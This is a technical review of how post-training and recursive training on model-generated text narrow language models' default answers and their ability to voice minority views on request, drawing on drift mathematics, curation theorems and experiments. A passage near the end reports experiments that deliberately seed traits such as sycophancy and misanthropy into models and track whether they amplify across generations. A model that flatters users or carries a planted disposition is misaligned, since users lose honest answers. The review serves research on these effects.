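Tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy on the World Values Survey task only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its log loss from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from 22% to under 2%. When the tuned model was wrong, it gave very little probability to what the person actually said.

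Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may give models such strong prior expectations that a few examples cannot override them. If so, part of what they measured follows from default collapse, since a view with a small mixing weight takes more examples to bring out. Spectrum Suite mostly tests steering by examples, so its results leave open whether a direct instruction would also have less effect.

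They also report that post-training harms a model's coverage of valid outputs and its match to a target distribution, such as a population's opinions. They test coverage by drawing 100 answers to the same prompt and counting the distinct valid ones. This measures variety across responses, so it is closer to default output than to steerability, and it differs from Overton coverage, which concerns a single response. They propose a different form of post-training as a remedy.

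### From Llama 3.1 to Tulu 3

The developers of Tulu 3 released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so researchers can study the stages separately. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that software can check. Ziaei (2026) tested all three checkpoints and their base model, Llama 3.1 70B, in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*.

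Ziaei measured steered output by giving the model a description, about 60 words long, of a real respondent to the World Values Survey and asking how that person would answer. The descriptions included age, country, religion and general outlook. The test used 10,000 respondent-question pairs from twelve countries. The main score is the spread of the model's answers within a country divided by the spread among real people there, so a score of 1 means equal spread.

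The model always gave its likeliest answer, so it could vary its answers to a question only when the persona changed. The score therefore reflects how much difference a persona makes. Ziaei also reports the spread separately for five WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and seven others:

| Model | Accuracy | Spread, all | Spread, WEIRD | Spread, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
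| Llama 3.1 base | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After RLVR | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning halved the spread, and the later stages barely changed it. Fine-tuning also created a gap between the WEIRD countries and the rest. Afterward, the model was more likely to give the same answer for two different Nigerian personas than for two different Australian ones.

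But a smaller spread isn't necessarily less faithful. A 60-word persona leaves much about a person unspecified, and Ziaei estimates that making the best possible single guess for each persona would give a spread of only about 0.31. Some of the base model's variety must have been noise, since its answers varied more than those of real people. The base model also received a plain text prompt while the others received a chat prompt, so the first step in the table changes both the training and the prompt format.

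The accuracy column gives another reason for caution. None of the four models reached 52.6%, the accuracy of ignoring the persona and always giving each question's most common answer. The base model responded strongly to personas but did not predict individuals well.

Ziaei then trained the Tulu DPO model further on real survey answers. Accuracy rose to 57.9%, while the overall spread fell to 0.50 and Nigeria's to 0.11. Nigeria's spread is below the estimated 0.31 for a best guess there, so the model's answers did not reflect differences between Nigerian personas that predict answers. Sampling at temperature 1.0 changed only 3.7% of the answers, and the overall spread was still only 0.51. So human data do not prevent narrowing if the training rewards the most probable answer.

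One question asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The further-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 personas, although real respondents in Kenya averaged 3.44. GPT-4o's answers did not vary either. But when Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state a distribution of answers and then sampled from it, the spread on this question rose from 0 to 1.02. GPT-4o could therefore produce some of the disagreement among people on this question, but did not do so when it answered as individual personas. The method lowered overall accuracy by 12 points and exaggerated disagreement on questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as the importance of family.

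### The stage at which variety falls

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the harmful stage depends on the data, although the Tulu results might suggest that it is supervised fine-tuning. They measured only default output, by drawing 16 responses to each prompt without requesting a perspective and calculating how far apart the responses were in meaning.

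They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. It has a Think line, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct line, which answers directly. Another line, RL-Zero, skips supervised fine-tuning and DPO and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

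| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines went through the same three stages and ended with similar diversity, but they lost diversity at different points. Karouzos and colleagues connect this to the training text. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, while the Instruct model's examples came from a wider range of sources. Diversity didn't return when the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning first, so the reasoning format was not the cause.

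The Think line lost the most on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics, where its diversity fell 78% below the base model's. But responses with similar meanings can still take different stances. By a separate measure of logical conflict, the Think model's responses to PRISM still tended to contradict one another, while the Instruct model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the contradictions reflect different viewpoints or incoherence. For a question like the town's, a researcher would have to label each response as for or against, as Lake and colleagues did with Llama 2.

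Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, and losing that part is an improvement. On six tasks with answers that software can check, Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all responses with that of the correct ones. Among correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. This method cannot separate a lost viewpoint from a lost mistake on contested questions, because they have no answer key.

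Training can also reverse part of the loss. The Instruct line starts from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model, so most of the diversity had already gone. Further fine-tuning on the broader data recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The Instruct model's later DPO stage removed more than half of that gain.

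## Why recursive training could erode one and spare the other

Post-training narrows a model's default output because the examples or preferences people provide favour certain answers. Recursive training can narrow it even without this bias, because each model learns from only a sample of the previous model's answers. Whether recursive training also makes models less steerable depends on which prompts produced the sample, which weights the next model starts from, and who chooses the training text.

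### Losing a view by chance

Suppose 2% of a model's default answers to the town's question say the centre should close only at weekends. The model writes N = 100 answers to the bare question, and its successor learns to express each view with a probability equal to that view's frequency among the 100 answers. The successor then writes 100 answers for the next generation, and so on.

The chance that none of the first 100 answers mentions weekends is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. There is a 27% chance of exactly one such answer, which halves the view's share, and a 32% chance of three or more, which raises it. The average share across all outcomes is still 2%. But the share can fall to zero in any later generation, even after rising, and once it does, the view can't come back. After ten generations, the weekend view has disappeared in about 70% of runs.

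The weekend view eventually disappears in 98% of runs. A run stops changing only when all 100 answers express the same view, so the weekend view's share ends at either 100% or zero. Its average share across runs stays at 2%, so it must reach 100% in 2% of them.

Biologists call this process Wright-Fisher drift and use it to describe how gene variants spread or die out by chance. *Structural Drift* (2010) compares it to flipping a biased coin many times, resetting the bias to the observed share of heads, and flipping again. According to *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), the simplest language models, which only record how often each word occurs, follow Wright-Fisher drift exactly when they are trained on their own output.

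If p is a view's share, p(1 − p) measures how much the answers vary on it. Writing p′ for the share in the next generation, the average loss of variation follows from the variance of a random sample:

E[p′] = p and Var(p′) = p(1 − p)/N

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/N = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/N)

With 100 answers, the expected variation falls by 1% per generation, so it takes 69 generations to halve. After ten generations, about 90% of it remains on average, but most runs have already lost the weekend view. A general diversity score could therefore stay high while rare views disappear.

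Xu and colleagues prove something similar for a bell curve when each generation re-estimates its variance from a fixed number of samples. The probability that the variance has shrunk to almost nothing approaches 1, so the typical run loses its diversity. The average squared error of the estimate still grows without limit, because a few runs have enormous variance.

Larger samples slow drift. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, gives the equivalent rule for organisms with two copies of each gene, and calculates a half-life of 1.38 million generations for a population of about a million. A rare view's risk of being lost depends on how many copies of it the sample is likely to contain. In 10,000 answers, a 2% view has about 200 copies and is very unlikely to disappear in one generation, but a 0.02% view has about two copies and the same 13% risk as before. So in a very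 large corpus, drift threatens only very rare views. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) adds that tracking exact counts catches such losses where bell-curve approximations miss them.

### Departures from pure chance

Real models don't copy their data exactly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) uses Wright-Fisher drift as a reference but lists three other influences on a trained network: approximation error, optimisation noise, and the network's tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others.

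The sampling method can matter more than drift. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that methods that favour likely text would over-represent common outputs even if the model were perfect. If a question has two possible answers, with probabilities of 98% and 2%, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 in every generation reduces the rarer answer to 0.8% after one generation and to less than 1 in 100,000 after five, however large the sample.

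The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. *Break Step* considers software that reuses the same random numbers for every request. In its model, when a token is rare, 2,100 answers generated this way add about a thousand times as much noise as 2,100 independent answers, so they are equivalent to roughly two independent answers. If the next generation reuses the same numbers, the error also continues in the same direction.

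Human text in the training data counteracts the loss. Suppose that ten of the 100 training answers in each generation come from residents, with new residents each time. A weekend view that has vanished from the model's output then has an 18% chance of returning in each generation. If the same ten human answers are reused and none mentions weekends, they can't restore that view.

A neural network also gives every token some probability, so "lost" may only mean extremely unlikely. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) treats the loss of a word from a language model's corpus as irreversible, but notes that an image model can still generate combinations of pixels it has never produced. A language model may be closer to the image model when what disappears from the corpus is a view that can be worded in several ways.

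### What the starting weights preserve

The analysis so far covers only answers to the bare question. The drift equations don't include the steered output, p(y | x, a), so any prediction about it requires an assumption about the weights.

If each model starts from random weights, it can't generate an argument for the weekend view once that view has disappeared from the training text, unless the prompt supplies the argument. It may also fail to respond to requests for views that remain common, because a training set of answers to the bare question contains no examples of a request for a particular view followed by a suitable answer. So steerability should disappear no later than the view itself, and possibly much sooner.

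If each generation is fine-tuned from the same base model, the tenth is the base model after one round of fine-tuning on the ninth generation's answers. It inherits whatever the base model learned about weekend closures from human text. The default may also erode less. Suppose fine-tuning moves the model only 90% of the way from the base model's default to the frequencies in the data. If a view has a 2% share in the base model and the data omit it, the fine-tuned model still gives it a 0.2% share, which means an 18% chance of it appearing at least once in the next 100 answers.

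If training continues from the previous model's weights, three things could happen to the steered answers:

- The ability persists, because the training changes only what the model does when nobody requests a view.
- The model forgets, because no training example exercises the ability and other changes to the weights gradually disturb it.
- The training overwrites the ability, because the growing preference for "yes" spreads to prompts that ask for the opposite.

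A simple calculation shows how much depends on the spread. Suppose that the sampling or selection favours "yes", so that each round doubles the odds of "yes" on the bare question. Ten rounds raise it from 70% to 99.96%. Under the opponent prompt, the model starts by answering no 95% of the time:

| Doublings that reach the opponent prompt | Says no as an opponent after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
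| 1 of 10 | 90% |
| 5 of 10 | 37% |
| All 10 | 2% |

The default output collapses equally in all four cases. No theorem determines how many doublings carry over, because that depends on how a particular network shares weights between prompts. Theorists usually leave out this part of the problem. For example, *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) explicitly sets aside catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training.

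Returning to the base model each round prevents forgetting from building up, but it protects less against overwriting. A single round of fine-tuning then has to make the whole shift needed to reproduce a collapsed default, and that shift can still spread to persona prompts. In the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, one round of one-sided supervised fine-tuning destroyed almost all steerability in multiple choice.

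### Ten personas with ten answers each

A developer could also change the prompts. Suppose the 100 answers come from ten persona prompts, with ten answers to each, and the successor is trained on each answer paired with its prompt. Then no persona can crowd out another, because each always supplies a tenth of the data.

But each persona now has a sample of only ten, and variation is expected to fall faster in small populations (*Population genetics of identity by descent*, 2014). Within each persona, the expected variation is multiplied each generation by 1 − 1/N, which is 0.9 instead of 0.99. About 35% of it is left after ten generations, compared with 90% when all 100 answers form one sample.

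Among the shopkeepers, 10% favour closing the centre, so there is a 35% chance that none of the first ten shopkeeper answers favours it. In the long run, the shopkeeper persona always says no in 90% of runs and always says yes in the other 10%. The model still responds strongly to the persona prompt, but it gives every shopkeeper the same opinion, which is sometimes the minority's. Bringing the factor back to 0.99 would take 100 answers per persona, or 1,000 in all.

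The weekend view's chance of surviving depends on how it is distributed across personas. If every persona gives it 2% of the time, it still survives in only 2% of runs for any one persona. If one persona gives it 20% of the time and the others never do, its overall share is also 2%, but it survives in 20% of runs because it competes only with that persona's other answers.

These figures assume exact learning and no sharing between personas. In a real network, the shopkeeper and restaurant owner personas use mostly the same weights. Sharing weights could help, because similar personas would in effect pool their samples, but it could also make all the personas give much the same answer.

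*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) comes closest to a theory of this case. It studies a simple next-token predictor with a separate probability distribution for each context. Under recursive training, each distribution narrows until only one continuation is possible. If we treat a persona prompt as a context, the result describes a model that can still distinguish its personas but gives only one answer for each. The result covers only contexts in the training data, so it does not show what happens to persona prompts when every sampled answer comes from the question without a persona prompt.

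The persona prompts also have to stay in the training data. If the developer removes them and trains the model on only the questions and answers, the model's default output reflects the chosen mix of personas, but the training doesn't teach it to follow requests.

### When people choose what to keep

Under drift alone, every answer is equally likely to be copied, but people choose which generated text to publish and which to delete. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) bases its theory on a common example of this selection. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, the user enlarges a favourite, and a public dataset collects the enlarged pictures.

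In their model, the software draws K candidates, and a curator picks one with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is how much the curator likes it. The next generation learns the distribution of the chosen candidates. When K is large, this gives

pₜ₊₁(y) = pₜ(y) · exp(r(y)) / Zₜ

where Zₜ makes the probabilities add up to 1. After t rounds, the model's probabilities are proportional to p₀(y) · exp(t · r(y)). This is the ideal RLHF solution when the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 1/t, so every extra round acts like a weaker penalty. A preference for "yes" of only 0.1 therefore takes the model from 70% to 86% in ten rounds and to 99.7% in fifty, although nobody ran RLHF.

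Ferbach and colleagues prove that the distribution converges on the most preferred outputs, which keep their original proportions relative to one another. If the curators like clean air and safe streets equally as reasons for closing the centre, both reasons remain, and every answer against the closure disappears. The average reward rises fastest while rewards still vary widely between outputs, and more slowly as that variation shrinks.

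A fixed share of human text in every round sets a limit. If half of each generation's data follows the original distribution, a 2% view can't fall below 1%, however much the curators dislike it. (This again ignores the luck of finite samples.)

Keeping all the old data is less reliable, because the human share shrinks with every new batch. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) analyse this case for bell curves in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. Without selection, the expected variance settles at a positive level, which by their formula is about 98% of the original for 100 samples a round. If each round adds only the samples closest to a target, the variance falls to zero as a power of the number of rounds, even though all earlier data are kept. A hospital that selects synthetic patient records by checking them against its own patients could cause this without wanting a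 narrower result.

### Curators who disagree

Ferbach and colleagues assume a single preference. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, let two groups of curators take turns at random. A fraction q of the choices follow the reward r₁ and the rest follow r₂:

pₜ₊₁(y) = pₜ(y) · [q · exp(r₁(y))/Z₁ + (1 − q) · exp(r₂(y))/Z₂]

Suppose supporters of the closure make 70% of the choices and opponents make 30%. If answers against the closure become rare, the opponents still look for them among the candidates, and their choices push the share of "no" back up. Falahati and colleagues prove that the share of the output that each group prefers approaches that group's share of the choices, as long as neither group much likes the other's preferred answers.

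That condition is demanding for small groups. Let s be the chance that a curator picks their own side's answer when offered one from each side, and assume that s is the same for both sides and that the pool of candidates is large. Solving the update rule for two answers gives a long-run share of "no" equal to (s − q)/(2s − 1), or zero if s is no greater than q. With q = 0.7:

| How often curators pick their own side | Long-run share of "no" |
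|---|---|
| 99% | 30% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 70% | 0% |

The minority survives only if its members pick their own side at a rate higher than the majority's share of the choices. If a group makes 2% of the choices, its members would have to pick their own side more than 98% of the time. Mixed curation therefore protects a large minority fairly well, but a small one only if its preferences are very strong.

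A view that neither group favours disappears as well. The weekend closure would survive only if it appealed to both sides as a compromise or if some curators preferred it outright. The proof also requires that both groups' favourites exist at the start and don't overlap, and it assumes infinite samples, which rules out drift. Real training is messier, though a 30-round test with a small Qwen model followed the predicted pattern.

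The order of the choices matters too. In *The Alignment Game*, by the same researchers, the model's owner filters the output first and the public filters what is left. Only the favourites they share survive. If they share none, the owner's favourites survive and the public chooses among those. If the owner kept only answers that offend nobody, the public could never bring back a blunt case against the closure, however many people wanted it.

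Falahati and colleagues also present an impossibility theorem. They argue that when two curators disagree, no recursive curation of this type can keep both sides' favourites, give both curators equal influence and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting distribution. This seems too broad. In the two-answer example above, two equally large groups that take turns at random meet all three conditions, since they end at 50/50 from any mixed starting point. The theorem is safer to read as a claim about curators who act one after the other.

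### Requests in the curation theorems

Ferbach and colleagues' theorem and the one about mixed preferences both describe a single distribution of outputs, with no variable for the prompt, so neither covers steerability. If only answers to the bare question go through the training loop, the theorems predict the default output but not the steered output, which would depend on the starting weights.

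We can extend these results by applying the update separately to each prompt, though this is an inference, not a proven result. Suppose that answers to "argue against the closure" also go through the loop, and that curators choose by their own opinion of the closure rather than by whether the answer did what the prompt asked. If all the curators prefer "yes", the steered answers move towards "yes" along with the default. If 70% strongly prefer "yes" and 30% strongly prefer "no", both outputs move towards 70/30. The result is the hypothetical model 3, which matches the residents by default but says no only 30% of the time when asked for view B. Mixed curation could therefore preserve the variety of the default and still destroy steerability. Curators who reward answers for following the request would have the opposite effect.

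Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, do include the prompt, since their reward depends on both the input and the output. They prove that two models that learn from each other's output settle into a stable state if enough of their data are real. They also find that more curation of one model can make it fit its users' preferences less well in the long run. But they measure average reward over test inputs, and a high average can hide failures on the few prompts for an unpopular view. A stable state may also contain very little variety.

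### Balanced answers as carriers of rare views

The drift calculation assumes that each answer expresses one view. An Overton-pluralistic default, which presents several views in each answer, could make a minority view more likely to survive. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers present the main positions, including weekend closure. The chance that none of 100 sampled answers mentions it is then practically zero. If drift acts on whether an answer mentions the view, the mention ultimately survives in 90% of runs, compared with 2% for a view that appears alone in 2% of answers.

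This suggests that balanced default answers could carry minority views into the next generation's training data and so help protect steerability. This hypothesis is based on the arithmetic of drift, and none of the theorems above proves it.

The benefit of mentioning a view would depend on the starting weights. A model trained from random weights can't voice a view that is missing from its data, so it needs the mention, though a mention may not teach it to argue for the view. If training continues from the previous model's weights, regular mentions might slow forgetting. A model restarted from the base model already has the view from pretraining, so it gains less. It could even become less steerable if fine-tuning on thousands of balanced answers teaches it to give a balanced paragraph whatever the prompt requests.

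Selection could also undo the benefit. If curators prefer short, decisive answers, they will filter out the balanced ones, and any view that appeared only in those will be missing from the training data.

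## What experiments on recursive training have measured

To find out whether a minority view survives recursive training, a researcher has to ask every generation of the model for that view. Two searches of preprints found no experiment that reports persona steering or minority opinions for each generation, though one may exist under other terms. In the published experiments, models continue ordinary text, give advice, or answer questions that have a correct answer. How much these experiments show about default output or steerability depends on the prompt.

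### Prediction error and entropy

Many experiments report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. At a perplexity of 20, the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) used perplexity to test whether recursive training degrades several models less than one. They divided Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, either OPT-125m or OpenAI's GPT-2. In each of ten rounds, the models wrote continuations of passages from the original text, and each model then trained further on an equal share of the pooled and shuffled continuations. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but the group of four had the lowest average perplexity over all ten. The group of 16 started badly, because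 each model had little text to learn from, and then improved.

Hodel and West describe knowledge collapse as "a degradation to a narrow and inaccurate set of ideas". They test for it with perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text, which doesn't measure ideas, default output or steerability. Averaging over models also hides how much they differ from one another. If four models each gave only one answer to the town's question, but two said yes and two said no, a resident who consulted all four would still hear both sides.

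Perplexity can even improve while a model's predictions narrow, as Zhang (2026) shows in *Silent Collapse*. Zhang also tracked entropy, which here measures how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities on a fixed set of passages. These are the results for GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, with and without 10% real text in the training data:

| Generation | Entropy, no real text | Perplexity, no real text | Entropy, 10% real | Perplexity, 10% real |
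|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

When trained without real text, the model seemed to improve for two generations while its entropy was already falling. In five runs with a small model and the TinyStories data, entropy also fell a median of two generations before perplexity rose.

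Zhang then tried to repair checkpoints from one of the TinyStories runs by training them on a little real data. With 0.5% real data and 400 training steps, the checkpoint from generation 4 recovered to a perplexity of 57, but the one from generation 8 only to 124. With 10% real data and 1,600 steps, every checkpoint tested recovered to between 37 and 41. Later checkpoints therefore needed more real data or more training to recover. The recovery doesn't show that the lost information was still in the weights, because the models could have relearned it from the real data.

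### Variety of wording

*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) measured how recursive training affects the linguistic diversity of the text models write, rather than their performance. According to a summary by Proskurina and colleagues, the text became less varied in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning over the generations.

Some of the fastest losses come from the software that draws the random numbers. *Break Step* restarts every generation from the base model and has models continue the first 8 to 16 words of Wikipedia paragraphs. The random draws depend on a starting number called a seed, and the experiment varies whether all requests share a seed and whether the same seeds are reused in every generation. The table gives the fraction of four-word sequences that are unique after three generations, which was 0.98 or higher at the start of every chain.

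| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for all requests, the same in every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One for all requests, new in every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| One per request, the same in every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| One per request, new in every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The text became repetitive quickly only when the requests shared a seed and each round reused that seed. Fine-tuning makes the words favoured by the seed's random draws more probable, and the same draws then favour those words again in the next round.

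The loss of variety came partly from the sampling and partly from the weights. The third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B recovered most of its variety when each request used a separate seed, but 46% of its continuations still opened with the phrase that had appeared in all of them under the shared seed. A test that used only the shared seed would have overstated the loss.

Repetition caused by a shared seed may affect published results. *Break Step* reports that a peer-reviewed study of model collapse with Gemma-2-27B used one seed for many identical prompts, and that most of the data the study released for one generation contain about as much repetition as the shared seed would produce. Separate seeds don't guarantee good text, though. Three of the eight models tested became incoherent within three generations while their diversity scores stayed high.

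Even with careful sampling, whether variety rises or falls depends on how researchers measure it. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers favour closing the town centre, 29% oppose it to protect the shops, and 1% mention ambulances. If recursive training changed these shares to 50%, 50% and 0%, the model would have lost the view about ambulances, but the chance that two randomly drawn answers agree would fall from 57% to 50%.

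*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-2's word use. The model trained first on text from five books and then on its own output for nine generations, each time continuing from its latest weights. In samples of 13,000 words, the last generation used 24% fewer distinct words than generation 0. But its collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher, so two words drawn at random were about half as likely to be the same. The model had lost rare words, while the most common ones, mainly words such as "the", made up a smaller share of its text.

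The measures disagreed only when the model wrote its training text at a temperature between about 0.93 and 1.04. Below that range, the model lost distinct words and its most common word became more dominant. Above it, both trends reversed. Srivastava saw the same disagreement after fine-tuning on human text, even as the model's predictions improved, so the disagreement alone is not evidence of damage.

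Starting each generation from the base model slows these changes but doesn't always stop them. *SIGMA* (2026) reports on 50 generations trained this way, with real text mixed into the training data and the same test prompts throughout. The outputs grow mildly but steadily more alike in meaning.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) also restarted from the base model, using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 continuations of short passages. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It stayed high when they kept only the 70% of passages that worked best for tasks such as answering questions, but not when they kept a random 70%.

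These measures all describe the form of a model's unprompted text, not the views it expresses. For example, a model could write a thousand differently worded arguments for closing the town centre and none against it.

### Political slant

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) come closer to measuring views in *Bias Amplification*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US political news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The fine-tuned model, generation 0, wrote a synthetic version of every article, and they trained generation 1 on these versions. They continued to generation 10, replacing all the training text each time.

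A separate classifier labelled the political slant of each synthetic article. On real articles it was accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 0.92 out of 1. These are the shares it labelled right-leaning:

| Model | Right-leaning |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 46.8% |
| Generation 0, after training on the real articles | 53.7% |
| Generation 6, the peak | 67.6% |

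The centrist share stayed at about 35% throughout the synthetic training, so almost no output can have been left-leaning by generation 6. One original article discussed why Donald Trump would find it hard to retreat on immigration, but by generation 4 the synthetic version mostly praised his personal qualities.

To write a synthetic article, a model received the original headline and then each 64-token block of the original text, and it predicted the next 64 tokens after each. When the original article was left-leaning, every prompt contained left-leaning human text. This is a weak form of steering by example, because the prompt shows a perspective without asking for it. The near absence of left-leaning output suggests that these examples had little effect. But they also had little effect on the original GPT-2, since the classifier labelled only about 5% of its articles left-leaning. The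 experiment therefore doesn't show that recursive training made GPT-2 less steerable.

The figures are also of little use for estimating the probabilities for any one article, because the models always gave their most likely continuation. The classifier was trained on real journalism, but by generation 10 the text was largely incoherent, so its labels for late generations are less reliable than one would expect from its test score.

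Wang and colleagues argue that slant and loss of quality have separate causes. The slant kept growing even when countermeasures kept the text readable, and the neurons associated with slant were largely different from those associated with loss of quality. Their most successful countermeasure reduced both problems when training began with the balanced articles, but it did not prevent the slant from growing when the first model was trained only on centrist articles.

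### Traits seeded on purpose

A newer experiment with larger models suggests that growing slant may be unusual. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism, misanthropy and pessimism about Nvidia's share price. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They then had the model answer requests for everyday advice and trained the next model on those answers.

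Another language model rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first seeded model.

Under supervised fine-tuning, each generation started again from the original model, and traits mostly persisted or faded. When a trait did grow, a small change in the setup could stop it. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 24 seed examples, superstitious optimism grew when each generation learned from 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it almost disappeared by the sixth generation. Larger samples mainly kept traits stable, and a mystical, effusive tone lasted for 20 generations without growing.

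The team ran a similar test in which base models of up to 32 billion parameters wrote free-form documents. The trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. In both tests, when a trait grew, the text usually became less coherent. At its highest scores, the optimistic model wrote little except lucky emojis.

With DPO, whether the traits grew depended on the weights each round started from. The researchers treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's answers as rejected. When each round continued from the previous weights, the traits reliably grew. When each round restarted from the original model, they mostly didn't, and in the one exception growth stopped after the second round. One reason may be that the original model lacks the trait, so every round rewards the same difference, and the effects add up when the weights carry over.

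These tests do measure default output, because the advice requests name no perspective. They also show that a measure of wording can't replace a measure of views. In the DPO runs, the models' choice of words at first became less predictable as the trait grew stronger, even though their answers were converging on one outlook.

The results don't extend directly to minority views, however. The seeded traits were mostly absent from the original model's default output, so as a trait faded, the output moved back toward what the original model would have said. A minority view that the base model already expresses is different, because restarting from the base model restores it. The team also didn't ask a misanthropic model to speak warmly of people, so we don't know how steerable the later generations were.

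### Stereotypes and general knowledge

Proskurina and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of restarted and continued weights. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had generated. It generated these either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real biography or by following an instruction with three real examples.

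For the main test, the model reads a real biography and chooses between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap summarises how much its accuracy differs between men's and women's biographies in each profession. The team also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Before the synthetic training, the gender gap was 13.2 and the MMLU score was 42.1%. These are the results after five rounds:

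| Weights | How the model wrote biographies | Gender gap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | From real openings | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Continued | From examples | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Restarted | From real openings | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Restarted | From examples | 18.9 | 37.3% |

The restarted models lost 3 to 5 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the continued models lost 10 and 18. But the gender gap widened even in the restarted models, so some of the bias must have passed through the generated text.

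Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before standard measures show any damage. Perplexity improved in every setting, falling from 16.1 to 10.6 in one of them. But they computed it on each round's own training data, so the improvement means that the biographies became easier to predict, not that the model got better at predicting human writing.

The MMLU scores only partly support the conclusion. In the first row, the gender gap rose to 15.8 after one round, when MMLU had hardly changed. The gap then stayed nearly level for two rounds while MMLU fell to 35.5%, before jumping to 20.4. In the second row, the gap rose to 18.8, then fell as the model's knowledge dropped to the level of guessing. This fall doesn't show that the model became fairer, because it had also become worse at recognising professions.

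The measures of bias also gave conflicting results. In the first row, a score for gender stereotypes in the model's probabilities doubled, but the rate at which the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotypical version of a sentence fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

The questions in the profession test have correct answers and do not specify a perspective, so the test measures neither default output on contested questions nor steerability. A biased model might still write a convincing biography of a female surgeon when asked for one.

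### Facts and skills on request

The MMLU results show that recursive training can weaken abilities a model needs to respond to a prompt. Two other studies examine such abilities in more detail.

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google assistant model, for up to 14 generations on Wikipedia text and its own continuations. After each generation, they tested the model on 100 exam questions in each of five subjects. They describe each generation as a light fine-tuning of the base model, although the model's gradual decline would also fit training that continues from the previous generation's weights.

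When all the training text was synthetic, accuracy fell early and the answers eventually turned into gibberish. When half was synthetic, the model for a time still gave well-formed, confident answers that were increasingly wrong. A model can therefore keep following the form of a request after the content of its answers has become wrong. The same could happen with a persona, if a model still opened with "As a shopkeeper" but could no longer produce shopkeepers' arguments.

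How long the ability lasted depended on the prompt's format. When half the training text was synthetic, accuracy on US history questions fell to the level of guessing by generation 6 if the prompt included worked examples. If the prompt asked for a short answer, accuracy stayed above that level until about generation 8. Accuracy declined more gradually when the prompt was a question with no examples.

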